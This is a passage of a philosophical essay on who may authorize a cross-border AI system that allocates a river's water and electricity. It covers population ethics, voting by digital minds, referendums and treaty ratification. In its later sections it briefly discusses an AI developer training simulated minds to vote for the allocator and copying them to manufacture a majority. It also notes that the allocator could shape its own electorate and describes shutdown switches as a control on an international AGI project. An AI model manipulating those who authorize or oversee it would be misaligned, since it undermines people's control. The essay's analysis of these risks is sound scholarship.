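| Future people who exist only under the large plan | 1,500 | – | 1 | 0 | 1,500 |
| **Total** | | | | **1,200** | **1,500** |

The large plan wins by 300 million votes, which is also the difference in total wellbeing between the plans (2,300 million against 2,000 million). Derek Parfit named this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, in which a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people with excellent lives. Giving every voter and guardian one vote, instead of weighting votes by stake, would make things worse, because the large plan would then win by 1,500 million to 200 million.

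Measuring something other than wellbeing, such as a list of basic goods, may not help either. Arrhenius notes that the same kind of result follows for any measure that allows the same comparisons between people.

Many people accept the all-affected principle because they want people to control the decisions that shape their lives. In this election, every living voter opposes the large plan, yet they all lose to proxies for people who will exist only if the proxies win. If the small plan had won, those people would never have existed, so none of them could have complained of being left out. The outcome also makes total utilitarianism, which many voters would reject, the standard for every decision about the river, although a democrat might have hoped that voters would debate such theories. Arrhenius leaves it open whether the result is a reason to reject this kind of representation or a new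 reason, based partly on democratic intuitions, to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Which possible people should count?

Now suppose that existing cannot be better or worse for someone than never existing. People who would exist under only one plan then have nothing at stake, and their guardians have no reason to vote either way. If those guardians abstain, the small plan wins by 200 million votes to none.

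This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it removes most of the protection guardians were supposed to provide. A plan might raise living people's welfare from 10 to 11 by draining the aquifer, and leave later generations at 2 when they could have had 10. If the plan also changes who is born, no future person would exist both with and without it, so no guardian would vote against it. Arrhenius expects that, on this view, "the present people will rule the world". A guardian couldn't even object to a plan that would bring someone into a life of misery.

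A guardian could instead represent whoever lives in a certain place at a certain time, such as the people of C in 2090. Each guardian would cast a fixed number of votes for the plan under which those people, whoever they turn out to be, live best. The guardian for C would oppose draining the aquifer, and a plan couldn't gain votes by adding people. But the guardian might favour plans that keep C's population small so that each person gets more water. Someone would also have to set the number of votes, and no formula based on individual stakes could do it.

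Guardians could have influence without having votes, and Arrhenius thinks the choice between kinds of influence needs particular care when a decision affects who will exist. A veto over irreversible changes, such as emptying an aquifer, would protect C's people in 2090 without letting their guardian manage the river in the meantime.

### Renewal by the people then living

It would be simpler for the mandate to lapse every ten years unless the people then living renewed it. A baby born on the day of the first vote could vote on renewal at 20. Nobody would vote on behalf of merely possible people, so nobody would have to decide whether existence can benefit them. According to a post published by Edinburgh University Press (2024), future people can neither consent to nor participate in how they are governed, and their voicelessness is "insuperable". That is true at the founding vote, but with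 renewal they would gain a voice when they reached voting age.

The remedy is weaker because it comes late. The allocator could empty an aquifer in nine years, and a vote in the tenth would not refill it. A and B might also have closed their old water offices by then, so people who disliked the allocator would renew it because nobody else could open the gates.

The allocator would also affect who lives in the basin and can vote on its renewal. Suppose its first ten years make farming in C so hard that people leave, and C's electorate falls from 20 million to 9 million. If those who remain vote in the same proportions as before, the allocator now wins the basin by 44.9 million votes to 44.1 million, because many of its opponents have moved away. To prevent this, the mandate could let people who leave the basin keep their vote for one or two renewals.

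Renewal also requires that people can still refuse it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that advanced AI could make institutions extremely stable, because engineers could build systems to enforce permanent treaties and constitutions. They also warn against making too many permanent choices early, especially choices that could remove the will to reverse them. If A and B built the allocator to enforce its original terms, a vote against renewal might have no effect.

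A renewal vote lets the people whom the allocator governs authorize it themselves. Guardians cannot provide this, because a ward, like the child in Justinian's code, has authorized nobody. But a renewal vote cannot protect people from what happens before they are old enough to vote. The mandate would do better with both, using guardians to block irreversible harm and regular votes to decide the rest.

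### What an AI system would need to qualify

AI systems might ask to take part in a renewal vote thirty years from now. In *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg (2022) argue that being affected or bound by a decision isn't enough to entitle an AI system to a vote. Existing systems pursue goals that a power cut can frustrate. But trees and viruses also have ends that people can frustrate, and hardly anyone thinks the all-affected principle entitles a virus to vote. Supporters of the principle must therefore be assuming something about what kind of being can have a say.

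Under the all-affected principle, a being must have patiency to belong to the electorate, meaning that its interests matter politically for its own sake. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg think it more plausible that patiency requires the capacity for conscious experience, such as feeling pleasure and pain, than the ability to form and pursue a plan for one's life. They reject the life-plan requirement because it would imply that the interests of small children and people with severe intellectual disabilities deserve no political concern. They hold that existing AI lacks conscious experience.

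For the all-subjected principle, they look for agency, whose meaning depends on what it takes to be subject to law. If agency is only a legal status, a legislature can grant it to almost anything. Rivers in India and New Zealand have legal personality, and Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot named Sophia. On this reading, A and B could make the river a member of the electorate.

Agency might instead require the ability to comply with the law. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg cite a study of self-driving cars in the Netherlands, which found that even traffic law is hard to automate because its rules are vague and sometimes conflict. But they expect more advanced systems to be able to comply.

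The most demanding reading requires the ability to recognize legitimate authority. Someone who obeys the law because it is the law thinks it has a right to direct them, and that takes moral judgment. This is hard to see from the outside, because people's general avoidance of murder looks much like their general avoidance of jumping off tall buildings. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg are unsure whether AI will ever be capable of moral judgment.

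In their view, a plausible account of the demos needs both agency and patiency. They conclude that AI systems may well be affected or subjected in the relevant ways, but find it "far less clear" whether any will ever be an agent or patient in the required sense.

### The allocator and the machines that depend on it

The table applies these conditions to the allocator and to some systems that might depend on the electricity it allocates. It uses the most demanding reading of agency.

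| System | Conscious? | Can it recognize legitimate authority? | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump controller | No | No | None |
| The allocator | No clear sign of it | Probably not, though it may comply with limits | None |
| Legal assistant that reasons about authority but feels nothing | No | Perhaps | None |
| Machine that can suffer but cannot follow a rule | Yes | No | No vote, but perhaps a guardian |
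| Faithful simulation of an adult human brain | Probably | Yes | A vote |

The mandate governs everything the allocator does, so nothing is more thoroughly subject to it. If A and B made the allocator a legal person so that it could sign supply contracts, the legal-status reading would give it a claim to vote on its own powers. That is a good reason to reject the reading, because founders could then create voters by registering new legal persons. The allocator's interest in the result would not be enough to disqualify it, however, since water engineers whose jobs depend on the vote can also take part.

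The answers about consciousness are the least certain. Bostrom and Shulman think it is not obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to some degree, and note that many theories, taken literally, would count even very simple systems as slightly conscious. If one of those theories is right, the allocator might pass the test for patiency but fail the test for agency, like the machine that can suffer but can't follow a rule. Its guardian would then have to work out what is good for a system that allocates water, which might be very different from what is good for a person.

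*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) examines a system with a much stronger claim to a vote. Emma is a simulated human brain, trained by a fictional company, OpenMind, for work such as filing taxes. She is subject to laws and social rules, but she cannot vote, own property or make contracts, and OpenMind stops her from forming political views that might anger customers. The paper concludes that excluding her from decisions about her circumstances plausibly wrongs her. Emma seems to meet all of Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg's conditions, so their doubts give little reason to deny her a vote, though they do bear on whether anyone will build a being like her.

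Her case also raises a problem that tests of agency and patiency don't solve. During training, OpenMind erases beliefs of hers that conflict with its goals. If it can do that, it can also train her to support the allocator, and her ballot would then give OpenMind another vote. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that engineered consent cannot reliably protect even a very capable AI.

The problem grows when OpenMind can copy Emma. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software can reproduce as fast as hardware becomes available, so digital minds could quickly come to vastly outnumber humans. The basin rejected the allocator by 8 million votes. If nine million copies of Emma, all trained to favour the allocator, could also vote, it would win by 55 million to 54 million. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that if minds that reliably support any cause can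 be mass-produced, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

Weighting votes by stake could make the imbalance even larger. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds on fast hardware could experience thousands of years in one calendar year, so each might have thousands of times as much at stake in next year's electricity as a human does. If the allocator divides the electricity, it also helps decide how many copies can run, and so influences the size of its own electorate. Its water schedules do this too when they change how many children people have, but far more slowly.

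A limit on copies, agreed before the vote by someone other than the allocator, would stop OpenMind from manufacturing a majority, but it would be harder to justify to the copies. Bostrom and Shulman argue that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status regardless of how they came to exist, though they allow that practical reasons might justify limiting the political power of illegally made copies. A copy of Emma who lost her vote because OpenMind had made too many of her could object that she had no control over how many were made.

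## Can one country's vote authorize allocation abroad?

The principles so far define the electorate as those the allocator affects or those its rules bind, some of whom live in a third country, are not yet born, or are software. If A and B wanted an allocator, each government would probably ask its own citizens, using its existing electoral roll. Many democrats would think that was enough, for better reasons than habit.

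### Why equals need a settled electorate

In *Why the Demos Should Be Bounded by the State*, Sarah Song (2012) argues that a vote is democratic only if the voters are political equals, with equal rights to vote and speak and roughly equal chances of influencing the result. Differences in money, knowledge and free time make those chances unequal. For example, a woman with two jobs has much less time than a retired lawyer to learn what is on the ballot.

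Song thinks that, in practice, this kind of equality needs solidarity, meaning that people give some weight to each other's interests for their own sake. A voter who gives way so that the group can agree expects others to give way to her another time. Solidarity also supports redistribution, since self-interest can explain why people buy insurance but not why they pay for a stranger's meals.

If the electorate changed with each decision to include whoever was affected or coerced, it would not last long enough for its members to reciprocate. Song expects that most political conflict would be over who gets a say, leaving less time for policy. States, by contrast, have courts that settle what people's rights are and police who enforce them, and their elected representatives know in advance whom they answer to. She calls the state's role "historically contingent but morally relevant" because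 states might never have come to do this work, but they do it now.

Her evidence about size is less helpful to A and B. Turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, but the main gap is between those countries and all the others. A already has 50 million voters, so expanding to a basin-wide electorate of 100 million might reduce turnout only a little. The worry about constantly changing electorates is also weaker if people authorize a mandate for several years instead of voting on each release of water. The argument therefore depends on solidarity and shared institutions. A, B and C have no common courts or parties, and a voter in A has little reason to expect that someone in C will return a favour.

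### To whom, by whom, about what

Miller also wants electorates whose members can live together as equals, and he thinks existing states will often qualify. But he argues that nobody can settle who should vote without also settling where and to whom the decisions apply (the domain) and which issues they cover (the scope). Oxford City Council decides on rubbish collection in Oxford but not health services, and few people find that undemocratic. Ideally the electorate, domain and scope match, so that a group decides matters that are properly its own, for the area where it alone lives.

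Miller doesn't discuss AI, but his questions show a mismatch in A and B's arrangement. The voters are the 80 million people of A and B, but the allocator's domain also includes C, and its scope is the flow of the whole river. A and B could fix this by giving C's people votes, removing C from the allocator's domain, or taking the main channel off its agenda.

Most theorists in the earlier sections would choose the first repair. Miller is more cautious, because an interest in a decision usually entitles a person to due consideration, not to a part in making it. A hiring committee should consider every applicant fairly, but the applicants have no right to sit on it. He also doubts, as Stilz does, that a vote always helps the newcomers. In a healthy electorate, each voter can expect to win more often than not over a long series of decisions, but C's voters could not expect this if A and B sided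 against them every summer.

Miller thinks states should withdraw criminal laws that reach people on the other side of the world and make reciprocal arrangements with other states instead. The equivalent for the river would be to stop the allocator from deciding C's supply. This is harder than repealing a law, because the allocator would still control C's water even if its mandate left C out. A and B would have to remove the allocator's discretion over that water, for instance by agreeing with C on a fixed release that the allocator could not change. Miller also allows for merging two units when neither can decide anything without serious consequences for the other, and a river basin may be such a case.

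### C is a country too

Song and Miller defend national electorates because of what citizens can do together inside a country. C's citizens also argue with each other, pay for each other's schools and vote their governments out. If an allocator upstream decides how much water C's farmers receive, C's parliament cannot, and C's citizens have an equal say over less of their lives. Anyone who defends A's vote because it lets a people govern itself must also want C's people to govern themselves.

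The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that democracy comes from a concern to have nobody above or below us. In *Two complaints about undemocratic exclusion*, Gray applies that idea to demands for inclusion across borders. It fits C's complaint well, because C's people may live under a perfectly equal democracy at home and still have the voters of A and B above them whenever the gates move.

On Song's and Miller's accounts, the yes votes in A and B can each authorize the allocator for the country that held the vote, including the people who voted no, but neither can authorize it for C. This would be true even if all 80 million voters in A and B had said yes, because neither country has the right to authorize the allocator for C, and combining their votes would not create one.

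A and B might answer that they claim no such right. They could say that they are managing water inside their own borders, and that if this affects people downstream, almost everything else governments do also affects people in other countries.

### When a side effect becomes rule

A national vote can permit some policies that harm people in other countries. When a large country's central bank raises interest rates, borrowers abroad pay more, and a farm subsidy can ruin foreign growers. Few people think a government needs foreigners' votes before it does either, and if it did, no country could have an economic policy.

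Song suggests several ways to deal with such effects without enlarging the electorate. States can limit themselves by treaty. Two countries can give each other seats in their parliaments, as Philippe Schmitter proposed, perhaps with votes on certain issues. Miller proposed in 2009 that representatives of the affected country speak in the other's legislature without voting. C's delegates could address A's parliament before it approved the mandate, and might change minds if A's members were undecided or badly informed. Song warns that powerful states could treat this as a token gesture. She also describes forums where randomly chosen citizens from both sides of a border would study a problem together and recommend a solution.

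These remedies suit side effects, but neither Song nor Miller says when a side effect becomes rule by an allocator. It seems better to say that the allocator rules people in C if it has a standing power to decide what they in particular will get, and they have no other way to get it. Another test would count C's loss as a by-product if A and B would have chosen the same plan had nobody lived in C. But A and B could pass that test by telling their allocator to maximize their own harvests, without mentioning C, even if it controlled every litre C received.

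Suppose C normally receives 15 units of water. If A plants orchards that use 2 more units, C's supply drops to 13. This harms C's farmers, but A doesn't rule C, whose government can still plan around the new figure, ration the water and perhaps buy more elsewhere. Suppose instead that a reservoir upstream holds C's 15 units and the allocator chooses when to release them. C still receives every unit, possibly at better times than before. But a release in January is useless for rice, so C's farmers must plant when the allocator's schedule lets them, and in that sense the allocator rules C even in years when it does no harm.

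The distinction between side effects and rule shows which kind of permission a government needs, not how bad its action is. A government whose decision has side effects abroad must stay within fair limits and take outsiders' interests seriously, but to rule people it needs their authorization. If the orchards took 14 of the 15 units, that would be a side effect and also a catastrophe. A's voters could not make it acceptable by approving it, because people's basic rights limit what any majority may do to outsiders.

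An arrangement can also cross the line without any new decision, as when a neighbour that buys the allocator's electricity gradually loses its other suppliers. No voter in A or B would have chosen this, so to stay on the right side of the line, a mandate would need regular checks on whether the neighbours still have alternatives.

### Three countries, four referendums

National votes have often dealt with matters that crossed borders. The table covers four such votes. The Icelandic figures are from Statistics Iceland (2010, 2011), and the eligibility rules are from its longer report, *Þjóðaratkvæðagreiðsla 6. mars 2010*. The Greek and British figures are the official results.

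| Referendum | Result | Turnout | Residents without a vote | Citizens living abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, March 2010: keep a law guaranteeing repayment to Britain and the Netherlands | 2,599 yes, 134,392 no | 62.7% | Foreign citizens | Could vote for eight years after leaving, and later if they applied |
| Iceland, April 2011: keep a law approving new repayment terms | 69,462 yes, 103,207 no | 75.3% | Foreign citizens | Same rule |
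| Greece, July 2015: accept the lenders' proposed terms | 38.7% yes, 61.3% no | 62.5% | Foreign citizens | Could vote only by travelling to Greece |
| United Kingdom, June 2016: remain in the European Union or leave | 48.1% remain, 51.9% leave | 72.2% | Foreign citizens other than Irish and Commonwealth citizens | Could vote for 15 years after leaving |

None of these electorates quite matched the territorial one that Song defends. She sees a case for letting foreigners vote in the country where they live, provided this is compatible with equality for existing citizens. Iceland excluded its foreign residents, although their taxes would have helped pay any debt, and its preliminary roll in 2010 included 11,154 people who lived abroad.

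### Iceland refuses a guarantee

The Icelandic bank Landsbanki, which sold online savings accounts called Icesave in Britain and the Netherlands, collapsed in October 2008. Iceland's authorities moved domestic deposits into a new bank, while foreign customers lost access to their money. The British government froze Landsbanki's assets under an anti-terrorism law (EFTA Court, *Judgment of the Court*, 2013). Each government decided what would happen to the other country's money without asking that country's voters.

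Britain and the Netherlands then compensated some 340,000 Icesave customers and wanted 3.9 billion euros back, according to DW (2010). That was about 12,000 euros for every person in Iceland, before subtracting anything recovered from the failed bank. The customers outnumbered Iceland's population of roughly 318,000. By the time of the referendums, though, the customers had their money, and the people abroad who still had a stake were tens of millions of British and Dutch taxpayers. Each taxpayer's stake was small, and none could vote unless they were also Icelandic citizens.

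Iceland's parliament approved repayment both times, the second time by 44 votes out of 63, but each time the president refused to sign the law and voters rejected it. Each rejection repealed one law but left the dispute open. After the first vote, Iceland's Ministry of Finance (2010) announced that it would keep working towards a settlement. After the second, the authority that enforces European market rules in Iceland took the country to the EFTA Court, and Britain and the Netherlands submitted observations.

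Iceland won its case in January 2013. According to the EFTA Court's press release (2013), the European directive on deposit guarantees did not oblige the state to ensure payment in a banking crisis of that size. The court also rejected the claim of discrimination. It based its ruling on the law as it stood in 2008, and clearer wording could have led to the opposite ruling, regardless of how Icelanders had voted. Landsbanki itself still had to repay the two countries, IceNews (2013) reported.

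The votes did protect Icelanders from taking on a debt without their agreement. Whether they also pushed Iceland's costs onto other people depends on who owed the money in the first place, and Icelandic voters could not decide that for Britain and the Netherlands.

### Greece rejects an offer

Greek voters were asked whether to accept conditions that the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund had set for further loans. The existing loan programme expired five days before the vote, so the offer they rejected had already lapsed. Taxpayers in the other eurozone countries bore the risk on much of the lending and had no vote.

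The no vote established that Greeks had not agreed to those terms, but it could not oblige anyone to offer better ones. Eight days later, eurozone leaders agreed on the outline of a new programme worth up to 86 billion euros, with conditions that many observers thought were at least as harsh. Germany's parliament voted on whether to open the negotiations, and it answered to German voters just as the Greek government answered to Greek ones.

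C's position is stronger than Greece's in one respect. Greece asked other countries to lend it money, while C asks them to leave it water that already flowed to it before the allocator existed. A people can refuse terms on its own behalf, but its right to demand the goods without those terms depends on whether it already had a claim to them.

### Britain leaves

The British vote was closer to a refusal of authority than its wording suggests, because leaving the European Union meant ending the authority of EU law. The vote affected exporters across Europe, Britons living in Spain, people on both sides of the Irish border and some three million citizens of other EU countries living in Britain. A German who had lived in London for thirty years could not vote, although an Australian who had just settled there could. Laura Valentini was also among those affected who had no vote. The margin was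 under 1.3 million votes, so the excluded residents might well have reversed the result.

The referendum was legally advisory. Parliament authorized the government to give notice in 2017, and Britain left in January 2020. The other 27 member states did not claim a right to stop it, but they negotiated as a bloc over money, residents' rights and the Irish border, and the departure agreement needed the European Parliament's consent. British voters could decide to leave the EU, but not how it would treat Britain afterwards.

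### What a yes and a no can do

By voting yes, A can authorize the allocator to manage A's water for the length of the mandate, and it can accept costs and risks on behalf of its citizens, including the 24 million who voted against. It can also permit ordinary side effects abroad and offer C a place in the scheme, which C may accept by its own procedure. Whether a set of national approvals would then be enough is a separate question. A cannot authorize the allocator to govern people in C, because A does not have that authority itself.

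C's voters refused that permission by 18 million to 2 million. They do not have to prove that the allocator would harm C. Even if the forecasts showed better harvests in every district, C's people could still prefer to manage the river themselves. Their vote would also bind the 2 million who supported the allocator.

But voting no protects a people only from being ruled. If A held a referendum on a treaty limit to its pumping and rejected it, the treaty would not bind A. The vote would not give A a right to empty the river, because the pumping would affect people downstream who had no say. For the same reason, C cannot use a no vote to make A and B abolish the allocator at home or build a reservoir for C's benefit.

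Iceland's refusal worked partly because the guarantee needed Iceland's signature. An upstream allocator can operate without C's consent, so C's no vote would not change how much water it gets, even if its complaint were a good one. For C's refusal to have any effect, A and B's mandate would have to require the allocator to let through a fixed share if C declines, such as the average flow of the ten years before the allocator existed. If this default were zero, C would have to accept whatever terms A and B offered, but if it were far above what C used to receive, C would be better off refusing every reasonable schedule.

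## Is it enough if every participating country ratifies?

A and B each voted yes, and each vote can bind the country that cast it. If C had also voted yes, each people would have accepted the allocator for itself, by its own procedure. This is joint ratification, the way democracies usually approve important treaties. It doesn't require A, B and C to form a common electorate, so each country keeps the courts, parties and habits of compromise that Song and Miller value in national electorates.

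### What a state's consent can do

International law rests largely on state consent. In a 1927 case about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the rules binding states come from their own free will. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't agreed to it. If A and B sign a treaty that limits how much C's farmers may pump, C isn't bound by it.

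C's refusal gives it less protection against what A and B do upstream. In the 1950s France planned to divert water from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, to generate electricity, and to return the same amount before the river reached Spain. Spain argued that France needed its agreement. In 1957 an arbitral tribunal ruled that France had to consult Spain in good faith but did not need its agreement. The tribunal might have ruled differently if Spain had stood to lose water. Still, the countries that sign a treaty can control the river of a people the treaty does not bind.

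In *Law Beyond the State*, the legal scholar Samantha Besson proposes a democratic argument for requiring state consent, though she doesn't think consent is what makes international law legitimate. Elsewhere she bases the argument on the fact that democratic states disagree. In the river case, C's citizens have already argued about the allocator and reached a decision as equals, and that decision would count for little if A and B could overrule it. Besson also requires that consent respect basic political equality and that states give it freely, fairly and with adequate information.

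Consent to a founding treaty can also lose its force over time. Besson and Marti observe that when international organizations gain power informally, they usually bypass most of their member states, to the advantage of a few powerful ones. An allocator's mandate could grow in the same way if A's engineers wrote software updates that C's government never saw.

### Governing together without becoming one people

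The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis calls democracy among several peoples "demoicracy", from *demoi*, the plural of *demos*. In *The Idea of European Demoicracy* (2013), she describes a union of peoples "who govern together but not as one". She rejects both a mere association of sovereign states and a single European state, because supporters of each assume that a democracy must have a single people. In a demoicracy, peoples open their laws and institutions to one another but keep their own democracies and the right to leave.

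Cheneval and Schimmelfennig (2011), in *The Case for Demoicracy in the EU*, work out principles for such a union by adapting John Rawls's thought experiment, in which representatives choose the rules of a society without knowing whom they represent. Rawls's representatives all represent citizens of a single society, but here some represent citizens and others represent whole peoples. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig think the representatives would agree that each people controls its own entry, its own exit and any change to the basic rules. A people could not be forced to join by a majority of states or by a majority of voters that included other countries' citizens, and its own government or parliament could not commit it alone.

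After the founding, majorities can make ordinary laws, as long as both citizens and peoples have representatives. This matters for an allocator because three countries couldn't ratify each release of water. C could accept a treaty under which two of the three countries set the yearly schedule, and any vote it then lost would be decided under a rule it had chosen.

*Demoi-cracy in the European Union* (Cheneval, Lavenex and Schimmelfennig, 2015) argues that states need this kind of arrangement when an international body redistributes or coerces, because such bodies create losers and so need democratic legitimacy of their own. Bodies that only help states cooperate in ways that leave nobody worse off may be able to rely on the democratic legitimacy of their members. An allocator that takes 5 units of water from C and gives them to B is redistributing.

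Demoicracy may not work well outside Europe, however. Nicolaïdis doubts that other regions should reproduce it, because European states were unusually determined to restrain their own nationalism and had an outside power guaranteeing their security. Even in Europe, Cheneval and colleagues find "a demoi-cracy without demoi-crats", since neither citizens nor political elites generally think of the EU as a demoicracy. Three countries that share only a river would have less basis for one.

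### Counting the river-basin votes by country

The table applies four decision rules to the river-basin ballots, treating the number of voters as the population.

| Rule | Result of the ballots | Allocator |
|---|---|---|
| Every country approves | A and B approve, C refuses | Rejected |
| Most countries approve | 2 of 3 countries | Approved |
| 55% of countries, with 65% of the population, approve | 67% of countries, with 80% of the population | Approved |
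| Most countries and most individual voters approve | 2 of 3 countries, but 46% of voters | Rejected |

The third rule is roughly the one national governments use to pass most laws in the Council of the European Union. It counts a country's whole population in favour if its government votes yes. The 36 million people in A and B who voted no are therefore counted in favour of the allocator, which passes and governs C even though nine tenths of C's voters opposed it.

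Switzerland uses a version of the fourth rule for constitutional amendments, which need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. The rule protects C here only because the vote in A was close. If A had approved the allocator by 40 million to 10 million, the basin's voters would have approved it by 60 million to 40 million, and C's vote would not have changed the result.

The Council's rule looks worse in the basin than in the EU because every EU member state ratified the treaties that contain it. The EU doesn't use the rule to adopt the treaties themselves. In June 1992 Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, and it could not take effect for any country until Denmark ratified it. The Danes approved it the following year, after winning exemptions from the single currency and several other policies. If A and B used the Council's rule to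 bring C under the allocator, they would be outvoting C under a rule its people never accepted.

### Holdouts and opt-outs

A veto for C could also block a scheme that was fair to everyone. Suppose the allocator would raise the value of the basin's harvests by 100 million euros a year. C could demand 90 million of that for signing, and A and B would still be better off than without the allocator. But A or B could make the same demand, and the countries might bargain for years while still sharing the water as badly as before.

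Seven American states faced this problem when they negotiated the Colorado River Compact in 1922. Arizona's legislature refused to ratify it, so Congress allowed the compact to take effect with six states. Arizona did not ratify until 1944, years after the Hoover Dam began operating. Nobody has the authority over C that Congress had over Arizona.

The Colorado also shows that a veto favours whoever benefits from the existing terms. The compact's negotiators relied on measurements from unusually wet years and promised more water than the river reliably carries. Rewriting the compact requires every state's agreement, so any one state can block a revision. Under the rule that Cheneval and colleagues describe, each people can likewise block changes to the status quo, which on a river may already favour whoever lives upstream.

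Cheneval and colleagues offer three ways out of a deadlock. The peoples that want to go ahead can found a new order, the reluctant ones can leave, or some can integrate more closely than others. Denmark, for example, could keep its own currency while its neighbours adopted the euro. But if C left the treaty, or A and B went ahead without it, C would still be downstream and depend on the same river. An opt-out, like a no vote, would protect C only if it were guaranteed a share of the water.

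### When refusing costs too much

Suppose C votes yes because it has no other source of electricity. Its factories run on the allocator's grid, and A and B have announced that they will supply only members. C has ratified by its own procedure, but it could hardly have refused.

The Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state signs it under an unlawful threat of force. The states that drafted the convention condemned economic pressure too, but only in a separate declaration, so a treaty signed under such pressure normally stands. The philosopher Thomas Christiano reports complaints that, in the talks leading to the World Trade Organization, rich countries bargained so hard with developing ones that they damaged the organization's legitimacy.

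Western Europe had a milder version of this experience in the 1960s, when the United States proposed a global satellite network. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized their technology wasn't good enough, so they negotiated for the best deal they could get. In the resulting organization, Intelsat, the United States initially held 60.1 per cent of the votes. The Europeans consented and gained from the agreement, but their consent reflected how little they could do without one.

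The right to leave can also become useless. Cheneval and colleagues warn that demoicracy loses its substance if common institutions take so much power and so many resources that the peoples can no longer speak up or leave. After twenty years under the allocator, C might have no engineers who know how to run its own water system. A treaty could require each country to keep enough staff, storage and generating capacity to manage alone for a few years. That would be expensive and use up some of the savings that made the allocator attractive.

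C's consent would also need to be informed. If the only forecasts available to C came from the people who built the allocator, its voters could not check what they were agreeing to.

### Who ratifies for a people?

A government can sign for a country whose people would refuse. Suppose generals rule C and accept the allocator in return for loans, although 18 million of its 20 million voters oppose it. Traditional international law would treat C as having consented. In a doctoral thesis, van Rooyen argues that state consent doesn't make international law legitimate unless the state's individual members have authorized it, arguably through democratic deliberation.

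Cheneval and Schimmelfennig limit demoicracy to democratic states. That rule would stop C's generals from ratifying for its people, but it would also leave those people, who already have no voice at home, without one in the treaty. A and B could hold C's place open and leave its share of the water out of the allocator's control until its people could vote freely, but they could not treat the generals' silence as agreement.

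Democracies also ratify in different ways. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig note that some EU countries must hold binding referendums on treaty changes, others hold them when the government chooses, and Germany and Belgium ratify through parliament alone. A government with that choice may call a referendum only when it expects to win, and voters may use it to punish the government. In the river basin, B's parliament might have approved the allocator by a wide margin or rejected it, and either result would have counted as B's decision.

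Joint ratification also doesn't settle which groups count as peoples. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig concede that their approach doesn't solve that problem. They point out that Estonians have a state and therefore a seat in the EU, while the much more numerous Catalans have neither. If a minority on A's upper river opposed the allocator by nine to one, as C did, A's vote would still bind that minority.

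### Formulas that already allocate across borders

Two European systems already use algorithms to divide scarce resources among people in several countries. Both are much narrower than the allocator, and neither sets its own aims.

Eurotransplant matches organs from deceased donors with patients in Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Slovenia. When a kidney becomes available, its computer ranks the patients who could receive it. Under the main kidney programme, patients gain points for a close tissue match, years spent on dialysis and being near the donor. The formula also takes account of how many kidneys each country has sent and received, which helps keep the exchange roughly balanced. A transplant centre may decline an organ, and the offer then moves down the list.

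The other system couples Europe's electricity markets. Each day, buyers and sellers submit bids for the next day, and grid operators report how much power their cross-border lines can carry. An algorithm called Euphemia then sets prices and cross-border flows to maximize the total gain to buyers, sellers and the owners of the lines. If power costs 40 euros in one country and 70 in its neighbour, Euphemia schedules flows to the neighbour until the prices meet or the lines are full.

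| | Eurotransplant | Electricity-market coupling |
|---|---|---|
| What it allocates | Organs from deceased donors | Cross-border line capacity, along with the trades that use it |
| Legal basis | National transplant laws, and agreements with a non-profit foundation in the Netherlands | A 2015 European Commission regulation, made under a law passed by the European Parliament and national governments |
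| Who may change the formula | Medical committees recommend changes, the foundation's board adopts them and national authorities approve them | Power exchanges propose changes, and the EU's energy regulators' agency decides with the support of two thirds of the national regulators voting |
| Did voters approve it? | Not directly, though elected parliaments passed the transplant laws | Not directly, though elected bodies passed the parent law |

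Both have a chain of authorization that begins with voters, but the chain is long and is weakest where the formula is decided. Few voters in any country could say how many points a patient gets for each year on dialysis. German law lets the national medical association write the detailed rules for allocating organs. German constitutional lawyers have objected that parliament should not let a professional body make choices that can decide who lives.

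Organ exchange is still a much easier case for joint ratification than a river. If Hungary left Eurotransplant, its patients would have fewer possible matches, but it would keep its own donors' organs, and no other country could divert them. C has no such fallback, because other countries could divert its water.

Electricity is an intermediate case. Switzerland is in the middle of the European grid, but the 2015 regulation barred it from the coupled market unless it reached an electricity agreement with the EU. Power that its neighbours trade with each other still flows across Swiss lines, because electricity doesn't follow the route in a contract. Norway is coupled to the market even though its voters rejected EU membership in 1972 and 1994. Its parliament agreed in 2018 to adopt a package of EU energy rules, and its coalition government broke up in January 2025 in a dispute over adopting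 more of them. Parliamentary ratification gave the rules a legal basis in Norway but didn't settle the argument over them.

### Shares and votes in an international AI project

Two proposals for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work, would also give some countries and people more say than others. Both are about building AI, not allocating water or food, but whoever controlled AGI would greatly influence what people everywhere received.

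Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a tentative design based on Intelsat. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and also the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Votes would be allocated according to equity, of which the United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Other countries, including China, could join and buy shares with votes, while companies could buy shares without votes. Another 10 per cent of the equity would go to countries in good standing.

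Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these decisions but could not pass them without other founders. To stop the United States from seizing the project, every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

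Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train the most advanced models would be "in good standing". They would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the AI and a promise that members would not use it to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would be shut out of all AI-related trade. The members would decide who was in good standing, so a country like Brazil could lose that trade through a vote it had no part in. Its cooperation would also be weak evidence of consent, given what it would lose by refusing.

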